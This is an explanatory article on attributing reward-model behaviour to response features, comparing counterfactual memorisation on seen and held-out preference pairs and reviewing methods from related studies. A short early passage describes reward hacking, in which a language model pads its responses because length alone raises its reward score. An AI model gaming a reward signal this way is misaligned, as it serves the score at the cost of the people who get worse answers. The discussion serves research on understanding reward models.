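# Attributing reward-model behaviour to response features, on training pairs and on held-out pairs

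## Reward models, preference pairs and the question to be answered

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how much a person would like the response. Developers of chat assistants use it in place of human judges, who could not read every response that a language model produces during training. A response may score well because it is correct, because it is long, or because it resembles the output of a particular language model whose answers people liked in the training data, and the number alone does not show why. Feature attribution for reward models is the attempt to tell these explanations apart. It has to be done separately for responses that were in the reward model's training data and responses that were not, because the explanations can differ. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova,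 2026) made that comparison on two public datasets of human preferences, and most of the procedure comes from that paper.

### How a reward model works

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, before it predicts the next word. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard construction, in which the developer adds a "linear head" that multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and sums the products into one score.

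That score is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in two steps. Developers first train the reward model on human preferences. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The language model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, so if length alone raises the score, its responses become wordy. Raising the score without improving the responses is usually called reward hacking. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several responses to a prompt (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). In September 2026, *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues) still called reward models a key component of post-training, the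 stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds two responses to one prompt, and a person has chosen one and rejected the other. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The reward gap is r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), and the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns it into a probability that the chosen response wins:

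p = σ(reward gap), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score gap of 0 gives p = 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, a gap of 2 about 0.88, and a gap of −1 about 0.27. Because p depends only on the gap, adding ten to both scores doesn't change it. A score of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

Training lowers the average of −ln p over all pairs. A pair with a gap of −1 contributes 1.31 to that average, a pair with a gap of 1 contributes 0.31, and a pair with a gap of 3 contributes only 0.05. Pairs in the wrong order therefore contribute the most and have the strongest effect on training. But the contribution never quite reaches zero, so widening a gap that already has the right sign always lowers the average further.

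### Why accuracy does not show what earns the reward

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Accuracy does not measure the size of the gap between the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a language model far more slowly than an inaccurate one if the accurate model's scores for likely responses are too close together. A more basic problem for attribution is that very different ways of scoring can give the same accuracy.

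In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used 30,000 pairs from a public dataset to train some reward models in the standard way and others with a correction that decouples the score from response length. They then split the test pairs by whether the chosen or the rejected response was longer.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs (%) | Chosen response longer (%) | Rejected response longer (%) |
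|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

The two Qwen models have similar overall accuracy, but the split shows that one of them relies heavily on length. The standard Gemma model does worse than chance when people preferred the shorter response. Its overall accuracy hides this because people chose the longer response in 58% of the test pairs. Always picking the longer response would therefore score 58%. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that this rule scored above chance on every preference dataset it examined.

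Length can still be relevant to quality. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often want detail, which takes more words. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with human preference in a dataset without causing it. Length is a shortcut only to the extent that people were choosing something else that happened to come in longer responses.

A reward model's behaviour apparently cannot be read off its training data. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, 2025) scored every possible one-token answer to value-laden prompts with ten open reward models and found large differences between models with similar training objectives. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing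 ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the two families, with identical data and settings, and the difference appeared again and persisted. One-word answers are far from ordinary use, but these results show that the same preference pairs do not determine the same rewards, so the trained model itself has to be examined.

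### Memorising an exception and applying a rule

A pair is "seen" if the reward model under examination was trained on it, and "unseen" otherwise. In one invented pair, the prompt asks what year the Berlin Wall fell. The chosen response is "1989." The rejected one is a long paragraph on the Cold War that never gives a year.

Suppose that longer responses won most of the other training pairs, and that the reward model has so far learned the rule "longer is better". On the Berlin pair this rule produces a gap of, say, −2, so p is 0.12 and the loss on the pair is high. Training can fix this in two ways. The model may learn to score direct answers above evasive ones, which would help with other prompts too. Or it may learn to recognise this pair by the words "Berlin Wall" and "1989", and leave the length rule unchanged. Either way, the gap may rise to 2 and p to 0.88, so the scores for this pair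 don't show which of the two happened.

A new pair shows whether the model has learned to reward direct answers or has only memorised the Berlin exception. Someone asks how many legs a spider has, and prefers "Eight." to a hundred words about arachnids. The model ranks this pair correctly if it has learned to reward direct answers. If it has only memorised the exception, the length rule applies again and p is back at 0.12. In that case, an analyst who looked only at the Berlin pair would conclude that length no longer counted for much, even though it decides the outcome on the spider pair.

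Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, worked out when a classifier takes the second route. In their example, most cows are pictured on grass and most camels on sand. The background is easy to learn and is enough to classify most of the pictures, but not exceptions such as cows on sand. If the pictures have no individual quirks, the classifier has to learn to recognise the animal to get the exceptions right, and it then works on new pictures. If each picture has its own quirks, the classifier can use them to memorise the exceptions, and training no longer pushes it to learn what a cow looks like. Their theorem covers a linear classifier under specific conditions, including that the misleading feature is much faster to learn than the true one. In the limit, such a classifier gets every training example right but classifies new examples by the misleading feature.

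Long text responses have many individual quirks, so the theorem gives a reason to worry about reward models, but it does not establish that they behave this way. Verhoeven and colleagues tested this directly and report that their reward models overapplied simple rules about length and compliance to unseen pairs. They also stress that memorising is not a fault in itself, since a model may have to memorise a rare or contested case that no general rule will cover. It matters which pairs a model memorises and what it falls back on for the rest.

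Comparing reward models that did and did not train on the same pair gives better evidence of memorisation than comparing scores on an old benchmark and a new one. Counterfactual memorisation, the measure at the centre of the procedure, is the difference that training on the pair makes. Malik and colleagues built a benchmark mostly from previously unreleased prompts, and leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. Verhoeven and colleagues cite the drop as evidence that memorised shortcuts inflate scores, but it is weak evidence because the benchmarks differ in other ways. The new one requires choosing the best of four responses instead of the better of two, which cuts the chance level from 50% to 25%, and it adds harder subjects. Malik and colleagues also checked for overlap with tests of finished language models, not with the training data of reward models.

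### Surrogates and attributions

A reward model has a billion or more weights, and none of them carries a label such as "length". Its behaviour can instead be explained with a surrogate, a small model that predicts that behaviour from features people can read. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's scores from only the length of each response, in tokens (words or pieces of words). The resulting curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped. This curve is already an explanation of a sort, because it shows how much score the reward model gives for length and where it stops giving more.

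Explaining a prediction based on eighty features requires a feature attribution, which splits the prediction into a contribution from each feature. Suppose a surrogate predicts how likely the reward model is to rank a pair correctly, and its average prediction is 0.65. For the spider pair it predicts 0.20. An attribution might assign −0.50 to the difference in length and +0.05 to the difference in directness, which together account for the shortfall of 0.45. Shapley values, which Verhoeven and colleagues used, are one principled way to make the split when features overlap or interact.

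An attribution describes the surrogate directly, and the reward model only to the extent that the surrogate predicts it well. A feature missing from the list gets no credit, and some of its influence will be attributed to features correlated with it. Attributions also measure only association. Testing whether length itself affects the score requires changing the length of a response, keeping everything else as constant as possible, and scoring it again.

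The procedure therefore has four steps in a fixed order. The first is to measure how well the reward model ranks each pair when the pair was in its training data and when it was not. The second is to describe each pair by its feature differences, which are the value of each feature in the chosen response minus its value in the rejected one. The third is to fit a surrogate to each measurement, compute the Shapley values, and compare those for seen pairs with those for unseen pairs. The fourth is to test the result by intervening on the responses or on the training data.

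### The two datasets

Verhoeven and colleagues used PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), and the English part of Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). COMMUNITY refers to that English part.

| | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| People giving preferences | about 1,400 | about 770 |
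| Conversations | 8,000 | 17,800 |
| Turns (one prompt and its responses) | 27,200 | 45,800 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Models writing the responses | 21 | 1 |
| What the person provides | a rating from 1 to 100 for each response | a choice of one response in four |

In PRISM, people opened a conversation on a topic of their own and received up to four responses from different models. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the number the slider recorded. The top-rated model then wrote two responses for every later turn. Ratings put all the responses to a prompt in order, so four responses can yield six pairs, and the difference between two ratings shows how strongly the person preferred one to the other. Each later turn yields at most one pair, so at least two thirds of the PRISM pairs come from opening turns, where the competing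 responses came from different models. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to stay within 50 words to keep length from confounding the ratings, so any effect of length in PRISM is an effect among short texts.

The full Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons from five countries, two thirds of them not in English. The English subset comes from people in India and the United States. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the responses. Zhang and colleagues had found that responses sampled independently, even from 21 models, tend to express much the same values, so they prompted this one model to write several responses with deliberately diverse values. Each choice yields three pairs, the winner against each of the others, but does not show the order of the three losers or how strong the preference was.

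These designs limit what an attribution can find, because a feature that never differs within a pair cannot explain any choice. For example, the identity of the model that wrote a response can explain choices in PRISM but not in COMMUNITY. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources and found that PRISM responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment responses differ more in topic and are fairly similar in style.

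Both datasets lean towards topics people disagree about. PRISM asked participants to have two thirds of their conversations about their values or something controversial. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models reached an accuracy of 63% on PRISM and 69% on COMMUNITY, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable for any reward model that gives each response a single score, because two people can make opposite choices between the same two responses.

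## Measuring behaviour on seen and unseen pairs

Getting both a seen and an unseen score for the same pair takes several reward models, because any one model either trained on that pair or did not. The models are trained with the same recipe on different parts of the dataset, so that some of them have trained on any given pair and others have not. Training one model is called a run.

Write pₖ(i) for the probability that the model from run k gives to the human choice on pair i, which is σ of its reward gap. If a runs trained on the pair and b runs did not, then

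TM(i) = (1/a) Σ pₖ(i), summed over the a runs that trained on pair i

TG(i) = (1/b) Σ pₖ(i), summed over the b runs that did not

CM(i) = TM(i) − TG(i)

TM is the training score and TG the held-out score. CM, counterfactual memorisation, compares the models' behaviour after training on the pair with an estimate of their behaviour without it. All three are averages of probabilities rather than counts of correct rankings, so if training on a pair raises p from 0.55 to 0.95, CM is 0.40 even though the models already ranked the pair correctly.

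### From label memorisation to memorisation maps

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, first defined memorisation for classifiers as the probability that a classifier gives an example its recorded label after training on the whole dataset, minus the same probability after training without that example. Feldman wanted to explain why neural networks that fit even mislabelled examples still do well on new ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, fall into many subgroups by species, angle and setting, and many of these may have only one photograph in the dataset. One photograph isn't enough to determine whether its subgroup is rare but will turn up again, or is a one-off. An algorithm that ignores all such photographs loses accuracy on the subgroups that do turn up again, so the most accurate algorithm has to memorise the useless photographs along with the useful ones. In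 Feldman's numerical example, 50,000 samples come from 50,000 types with long-tailed frequencies. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their type, and an algorithm that fails to fit them does about 7% worse than the best possible. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features.

Feldman's definition is impractical to compute directly. A standard error of 0.1 takes about a hundred runs without each example, or five million runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced the number of runs by training each network on a random 70% of the data. Each run then contributes to the estimate for every example, whether or not it trained on that example, and they needed only 2,000 runs for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About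 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing these from the training data lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size, so the memorised examples were more useful than average. The highest-scoring examples were a mixture of unusual pictures and labelling errors, which the score does not separate. A preference pair with high CM may likewise be either a legitimate exception or a careless click.

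Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the measure to language models and named it counterfactual memorization (CM). *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses almost the same definition. For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. CM was highest for documents of intermediate difficulty. The hardest documents had low CM because even models trained on them predicted them poorly. Documents with many near-duplicates also had low CM because models that had not trained on such a document had often trained on a copy of it.

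Because a low CM can have such different causes, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, plotted its two components against each other. For each of five language pairs, they trained 40 translation models, each on a random half of one million sentence pairs. Their "memorisation map" has the training score on the horizontal axis and the held-out score on the vertical axis, so CM is a point's vertical distance below the diagonal. One Dutch translation, which left out the "little adventure" in its English source, had a training score of 0.80 and a held-out score of 0.22. Another, which translated "one big lie" as "one big life", had a training score of 0.28 and a held-out score of 0.14, so the models barely learned it in 100 passes over the data.

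### Three pairs on the map

Three invented preference pairs show why CM needs the other two scores beside it.

| Pair | TM | TG | CM | Approximate reward gap, unseen → seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.41 → 2.94 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 2.59 → 3.89 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.10 → −0.85 |

Pair A is a memorised exception, like the Berlin pair. Models that have not trained on it tend to favour the wrong response, and models that have trained on it favour the right one with near certainty. Models don't need to memorise pair B, because what they learn from other pairs is enough to get it right. On pair C, the models favour the response that the human rejected, even after training on the pair, perhaps because the human choices on many similar pairs go the other way. CM alone doesn't distinguish B from C. It also cannot exceed 1 − TG, so the highest possible score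 was 0.07 for B and 0.75 for C.

The last column converts each probability back into a reward gap with ln(p / (1 − p)), which is exact only if every run gives the same probability. Training widened B's gap by 1.3 and C's by 0.25, yet both have a CM of 0.05. So training can considerably change the scores of pairs like B while their CM stays near zero.

On both of Verhoeven and colleagues' maps for reward models, most pairs are in the top right corner with B, and pairs like A are rare. A few pairs have a negative CM, meaning that the models did slightly better without training on them. These pairs are also mostly near the top right corner, and Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the negative values to noise.

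### Twenty-five reward models per dataset

The ideal experiment would leave out one user at a time, which would take about 1,400 runs for PRISM. Verhoeven and colleagues could do only 25 runs for each dataset.

1. They assigned every user to five of 25 held-out groups, one group per run. All of a person's pairs are therefore either in a run's training data or out of it together, and each pair is in the data of 20 runs and missing from five. A PRISM run leaves out about 280 people.
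2. They rearranged the groups so that the same users would not keep landing in the same ones. A first pass placed each user with the people they had so far met least. A search of 2,000 iterations then looked for assignments with less overlap and kept the best.
3. They trained a reward model on each of the 25 subsets, starting from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model from Meta. One epoch (a full pass over the data) of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses taught it the chat format. Three epochs on the preference pairs followed, with an extra term in the loss to keep the scores centred and, for PRISM only, another that asks for a wider gap where the person's two ratings lay further apart.
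4. They scored every pair with all 25 models and averaged the 20 seen and the five unseen probabilities separately.

The second step limits how many held-out runs any two users share, to address a confound. Suppose Ana and Ben have similar tastes and the same five runs leave both of them out. Every model trained without Ana's pairs then also lacks Ben's, which would have helped it predict Ana's choices. Her held-out scores are therefore too low, and her pairs look more memorised than they are. Two users share about one held-out run on average, but random assignment often produces pairs of users who share four or all five. After the search, no two users shared more than three.

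### How noisy the scores are

Suppose that p for a given pair varies from run to run with standard deviation s, and that the runs are independent. The average of 20 seen runs then has variance s²/20 and the average of five unseen runs has variance s²/5. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two, so the standard error of CM is

s√(1/20 + 1/5) = s√0.25 = 0.5s

If s is 0.2, the standard error is 0.10, so pair A's CM of 0.55 is 5.5 standard errors above zero, while a CM of 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. The five unseen runs contribute four fifths of the variance. Adding twenty seen runs would reduce the standard error only from 0.50s to 0.47s, while adding five unseen runs would reduce it to 0.39s. In practice, the unseen runs' share of the variance is probably even larger, because seen probabilities cluster near 1 and have less room to vary.

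The same formula gives the noise in the other designs, with s standing for the run-to-run variation in each study.

| Examples | Runs | Share of data in each run | Runs with / without an example | Standard error of CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (2020) | 2,000 | 70% | 1,400 / 600 | 0.05s |
| Text documents (2021) | 400 | 25% | 100 / 300 | 0.12s |
| Translations (2023) | 40 | 50% | 20 / 20 | 0.32s |
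| Preference pairs, 1B model (2026) | 25 | 80% | 20 / 5 | 0.50s |
| Preference pairs, 3B model (2026) | 10 | 80% | 8 / 2 | 0.79s |

Whether a standard error of 0.5s is small enough depends on how large s is compared with the real differences between pairs, and the evidence from earlier studies is mixed. Dankers and colleagues computed CM separately from two sets of 20 runs, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.94. Each set had a standard error of about 0.45s, close to the reward models' 0.5s. But a translation's score is an average over all its words, so it may well be steadier than the probability of a single choice. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that their ranking of documents was unstable with few models and began to stabilise at around 96 models, where the standard error is 0.24s.

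With 25 runs, leaving each pair out of 12 would have lowered the standard error to 0.40s, but each model would then have trained on only about half of the data and been less like the reward model a developer would build. Averaging over thousands of pairs also removes much of the noise, so a statement about long responses in general is safer than one about pair 31,407. Some noise remains because every pair's scores come from the same 25 models.

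### Unseen users, extra epochs and small adapters

Splitting by user changes what CM measures. The average PRISM user contributed about 41 pairs and the average COMMUNITY user about 178, and all of a user's pairs are removed from the training data together. An unseen pair therefore always comes from an unseen person, and its CM includes whatever the models learned about that person's tastes from that person's other pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that this could make differences between people look like differences between pairs, but reply that CM varies much more within users than between them. That is reassuring, but noise in the scores of single pairs adds to the variation within users, so the comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

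Splitting by pair would have been worse, because the three pairs from one COMMUNITY choice share their chosen response, and the prompt of a later turn contains the earlier conversation. A model trained on two of the three pairs would have a good chance of getting the unseen third right. This would raise the held-out score and lower CM, much as near-duplicates lower CM for documents.

Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately overtrained their models for three epochs, following Dankers and colleagues, who trained past convergence to study memorisation. Accuracy on held-out pairs was best after the first epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, and had fallen to 63% and 69% by the end of the third. They stopped at three because longer runs did substantially worse on held-out pairs and more epochs for every split would have exceeded their budget. Other researchers train reward models for about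 as long. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) used three epochs, and *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used four. But a developer who stops at the best held-out accuracy would get a model that memorises less. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that CM grew steadily with further epochs and that no document's CM fell significantly. The sizes of the CM values therefore depend on the training schedule. The order of the pairs may be more stable, and recomputing the maps after the first epoch would test that.

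LoRA (low-rank adaptation), by contrast, probably gives lower CM values than full fine-tuning would. It keeps the language model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, here with 22.5 million parameters, about 2% of the total. The earlier studies that Verhoeven and colleagues review largely agree that a model trained this way memorises less than a fully fine-tuned one of equal performance. Their own reward models still memorised training pairs, which would explain why the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch.

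Larger models also tend to memorise more, so Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, using eight seen and two unseen runs per pair. All three scores correlated strongly with those from the smaller model. The training score was slightly higher for the 3B model and the held-out score barely improved, so CM was slightly higher too. With a standard error of 0.79s, the new scores are too noisy to interpret pair by pair, and they were used only as a check. The agreement is still some evidence that CM is similar across the two model sizes and isn't mostly noise, because two separate sets of runs would not produce similar CM values if these were mostly chance. Both models are small, though, and Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusion about models above 10 billion parameters.

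### Cheaper substitutes

Training a reward model on part of a dataset and testing it on the rest gives a rough measure of memorisation from a single run. Feldman showed that the gap between training and test accuracy equals, in expectation, the average memorisation over the dataset. An analyst can also fit one surrogate to the training pairs and another to the test pairs, and compare the features that matter in each. But each pair has either a seen score or an unseen score, so a single split gives no map and cannot show which pairs the model memorised. The design that gives every pair both scores with the fewest runs is a fivefold split, in which each run leaves out a different fifth of the users. Its standard error is s√(1/4 + 1) = 1.12s, more than twice that of the 25 runs. Comparing a reward model before and after training on a dataset also gives both scores, but the difference reflects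 the effect of the whole dataset rather than that of the one pair.

Feldman and Zhang tried to save compute by training a network once and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. For a reward model, that layer would be the linear head. On a set of small labelled images, this method failed completely to detect memorised examples, and they concluded that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers. LoRA, as Verhoeven and colleagues used it, adapts weights throughout the network and so avoids this failure.

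Training dynamics are more promising, but only for the held-out score. This method records how the probability of the right answer changes from epoch to epoch during a single run on all the data. Examples that the model gets right early probably follow from general patterns, while those it gets right late probably had to be memorised. Dankers and colleagues found that the average probability over all epochs had a correlation of about 0.95 with the held-out score, although the model had trained on every example. The correlation with CM was much lower. They also averaged over 50 epochs, whereas a reward model that trains for one to three epochs provides very few measurements to average.

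The recent work on preference data most similar to these maps is *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It scores all the responses to a prompt with a language-model judge, an existing reward model or a comparison with a reference answer, then plots the average of the scores against their variance. The map is useful for choosing data. In one comparison, a language model trained on the third of the prompts with good and similar responses won 25% of its comparisons on a standard benchmark, against 18% after training on all the prompts. But the map uses only outside scores of the responses. It doesn't measure memorisation, because it doesn't compare models that trained on a pair with models that didn't.

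Influence functions come closest to CM in spirit. They estimate from a single trained model how the loss on example j would change if example i counted slightly more in training:

I(i, j) = −∇L(j)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

The gradient ∇L(i) gives the direction in which example i pulls the model's weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and ∇L(j) converts the resulting weight change into a change in the loss on j. With j = i, the formula gives the effect of an example on itself. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) used influence functions in this way to measure memorisation. However, the formula is a local estimate of the effect of counting a pair slightly less in training, which is not the same as leaving it out, and for a large model H itself has to be approximated. Min and colleagues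 note that the error may grow with model size and that checking it against the exact calculation is computationally infeasible.

Recent work on preference data mostly uses influence functions for a different purpose, which is to find harmful training pairs. Min and colleagues flipped 6.6% of the labels in a set of 15,000 pairs so that they favoured the longer response. They computed each pair's influence on a separate set of pairs in which people had chosen concise, helpful responses. Ranking by influence separated flipped from unflipped pairs with an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.71 for flips towards flattering responses. In the original, unflipped dataset, human checkers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. The calculation is fast compared with retraining, taking about 11 hours for 100,000 pairs.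 But the result depends on the separate set, and the AUC dropped to 0.62 when that set came from a different dataset.

This measures a pair's effect on other pairs. A pair can have a high CM without affecting any other, for example when a model memorises one odd choice. A mislabelled pair that resembles many others can also do harm without being memorised much. The method does not always achieve even its own purpose. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, who also used Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA, removed the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence and retrained. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on their 1,000 test pairs.

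Influence scores would also struggle to reproduce a split by user, which removes dozens of related pairs at once. Adding up the scores of the missing pairs can give the wrong answer because the effects of removing them may not be independent. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) explain that if two sources provide the same information, removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large effect. They instead fit a model that predicts the outcome of training from the list of data included, with terms for such joint effects. When they fine-tuned a language model on factual associations, this approach explained 67% of the variance, compared with 58% for adding up fixed contributions. However, it would not reduce the computation needed here, since fitting such a model for just 24 groups of training data in a small reasoning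 task used the results of 512 training runs.

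## Describing a pair by named feature differences

TM, TG and CM measure how well reward models rank a pair, but they don't describe the responses. To relate these scores to the responses' features, an analyst turns each pair into a row of numbers, with one column per feature.

### From two responses to one row

For a continuous feature, such as length, the entry in the row is the chosen response's value minus the rejected response's value. For a yes/no feature, the entry is +1 if only the chosen response has the feature, −1 if only the rejected response has it, and 0 if both or neither do. A fact about the user or the conversation is the same for both responses, so subtraction would always give 0. Its own value goes in the row instead, usually 1 for yes and 0 for no.

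In the earlier spider pair, someone prefers "Eight." to a long paragraph about arachnids. We assume that the paragraph is full of caveats and never gives the number, and that the user is 29.

| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 2 | 120 | −118 |
| Distinct tokens as a share of all tokens | 1.00 | 0.65 | +0.35 |
| Classifier's score for "approval" | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
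| Complies fully | yes | no | +1 |
| Hedges | no | yes | −1 |
| Contains a disclaimer | no | no | 0 |
| User's rating | 85 | 30 | +55 |
| User is aged 25–34 | yes | yes | 1 |

If the user had preferred the paragraph, the length entry would be +118 and the compliance entry −1, while the age entry would still be 1.

Such a row can't predict which response the person chose, because the chosen response always comes first. It predicts how well the reward models did. If held-out scores are high when the chosen response is longer and low when it is shorter, the reward models favour length on unseen pairs. Age can matter too, since reward models may rank some people's choices better than others'. Studies of human preference use a different arrangement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, predicted which of two responses, A or B, a person had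 preferred:

p(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is −1, 0 or +1 for feature i, and αᵢ is its weight. Swapping A and B turns p into 1 − p, so the person's age could affect p only in combination with a feature of the responses.

Coding only the difference between two responses discards their individual values. A 0 for disclaimers does not show whether both responses had one or neither did. A difference of 50 tokens could mean 60 against 10 or 260 against 210, although readers would notice the first far more. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of when people want an assistant to use what it knows about them, instead codes length as the natural logarithm of the ratio, which gives 1.79 for the first case and 0.21 for the second.

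### The 84 response features

Verhoeven and colleagues describe each response by 84 features in seven blocks. The last two columns give the share of pairs in which the two responses differ on a feature, as a range where the share varies between features in a block.

| Block | Features | Annotator | PRISM (%) | COMMUNITY (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 1 | masked language model | 29 | 15 |
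| Complexity | 9 | standard language tools | 63–99 | 60–100 |
| Dialogue acts | 23 | classifier | 95 | 90 |
| Emotion | 28 | classifier | 100 | 100 |
| Politeness | 4 | classifier | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based rewards | 16 | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.9–35 | 0.01–28 |
| Sycophancy | 3 | GPT-4.1 nano | 3–27 across both datasets | see left |

Anthropomorphism measures how far a response presents its author as a living being. The tool hides every first-person pronoun, and a masked language model estimates how likely each blank is to hold a pronoun for a living being compared with one for a thing. Complexity covers length, sentence length, syllables per word, the number of named entities, and the type-token ratio, which the table above lists as the share of distinct tokens. The detailed results list only eight complexity features, probably because the total of nine counts the number of sentences twice. They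 also list only 15 of the 16 rule-based features.

The dialogue-act classifier takes the prompt and the first sentence of the response as input, and scores that sentence as an opinion, an apology, a command and so on. The emotion and politeness classifiers take the whole response. For all three, the entry is the difference between the two responses' logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Two logits are almost never equal, so nearly every pair has a nonzero difference for all 28 emotions, even if both responses are entirely neutral.

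The last two blocks consist of yes/no questions that Verhoeven and colleagues took from earlier work and put to GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The rule-based features record whether a response complies fully, partly or not at all, and whether it hedges, passes judgement, comments on itself as an AI or recommends professional help, among other things. They are named after a method that combines such answers into a reward for safe behaviour, but here they serve only as labels. The sycophancy features are validation (affirming the user), indirectness, and framing (accepting the user's view of the situation without question).

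Annotators that use language tools count exactly but measure only the surface of a text. Classifiers take little compute but are limited to the categories in their training data. A language model can look for anything that can be put as a question, but it takes more compute. COMMUNITY has about 183,000 responses, so asking 19 questions about each produces about 3.5 million answers, which is presumably why the language model used as the annotator is so small.

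Sharma and colleagues instead had GPT-4 compare both responses and judge, for example, which was more assertive. This can detect that one response hedges more than the other when both hedge. However, a language model's comparison may depend on which response comes first, a problem that labelling each response separately avoids.

### What a reward model can only infer

The datasets supply further columns. PRISM adds 77 facts about the user, ten about the conversation (its type and the user's ratings of it), the model that wrote each response, and flags for non-English text, personal information and breaches of a moderation policy. COMMUNITY adds 28 facts about the user.

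A reward model takes only the conversation and the response as input. It can detect length or an apology directly, but it isn't given metadata such as the name of the model that wrote the response or the user's level of education, so it can respond to these only through traces in the text, such as a habitual turn of phrase. An attribution to model identity is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't identify the trace. An analyst can at least check that traces exist by training a classifier to predict the metadata from the text.

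User traits need even more caution, because they can affect a reward model's accuracy even when nothing in the pair reveals them. If one group of people chooses less consistently than another, every reward model will rank that group's pairs less accurately.

User margin, the difference between a person's two ratings, describes the human judgement rather than the responses. In PRISM it was also part of the training loss, so some of its association with the training score comes from the loss itself. COMMUNITY has no ratings, so Verhoeven and colleagues substituted two measures based on prompts that several people had answered. One is how much more often people picked the chosen response than the rejected one, and the other is the entropy of the choices, which is zero when everyone agrees. But only about 2% of conversations began with a prepared prompt, and a prompt that only one person answered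 looks unanimous unless the analyst treats it separately. Both substitutes are much weaker measures than the PRISM ratings, although the results use the same name for them.

### Short lists and long ones

Earlier lists of named features were mostly shorter. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues) used factors such as length, informativeness, fluency and factual consistency to analyse human judgements released by OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues used 23 features to describe 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Their regression predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also regressed choices on features annotated by a language model, and compared people with 32 language models. People were less sensitive to errors than the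 models and more inclined to favour responses that supported their own views. SEAL (Revel and colleagues, 2025) applied regression on annotated features to reward models.

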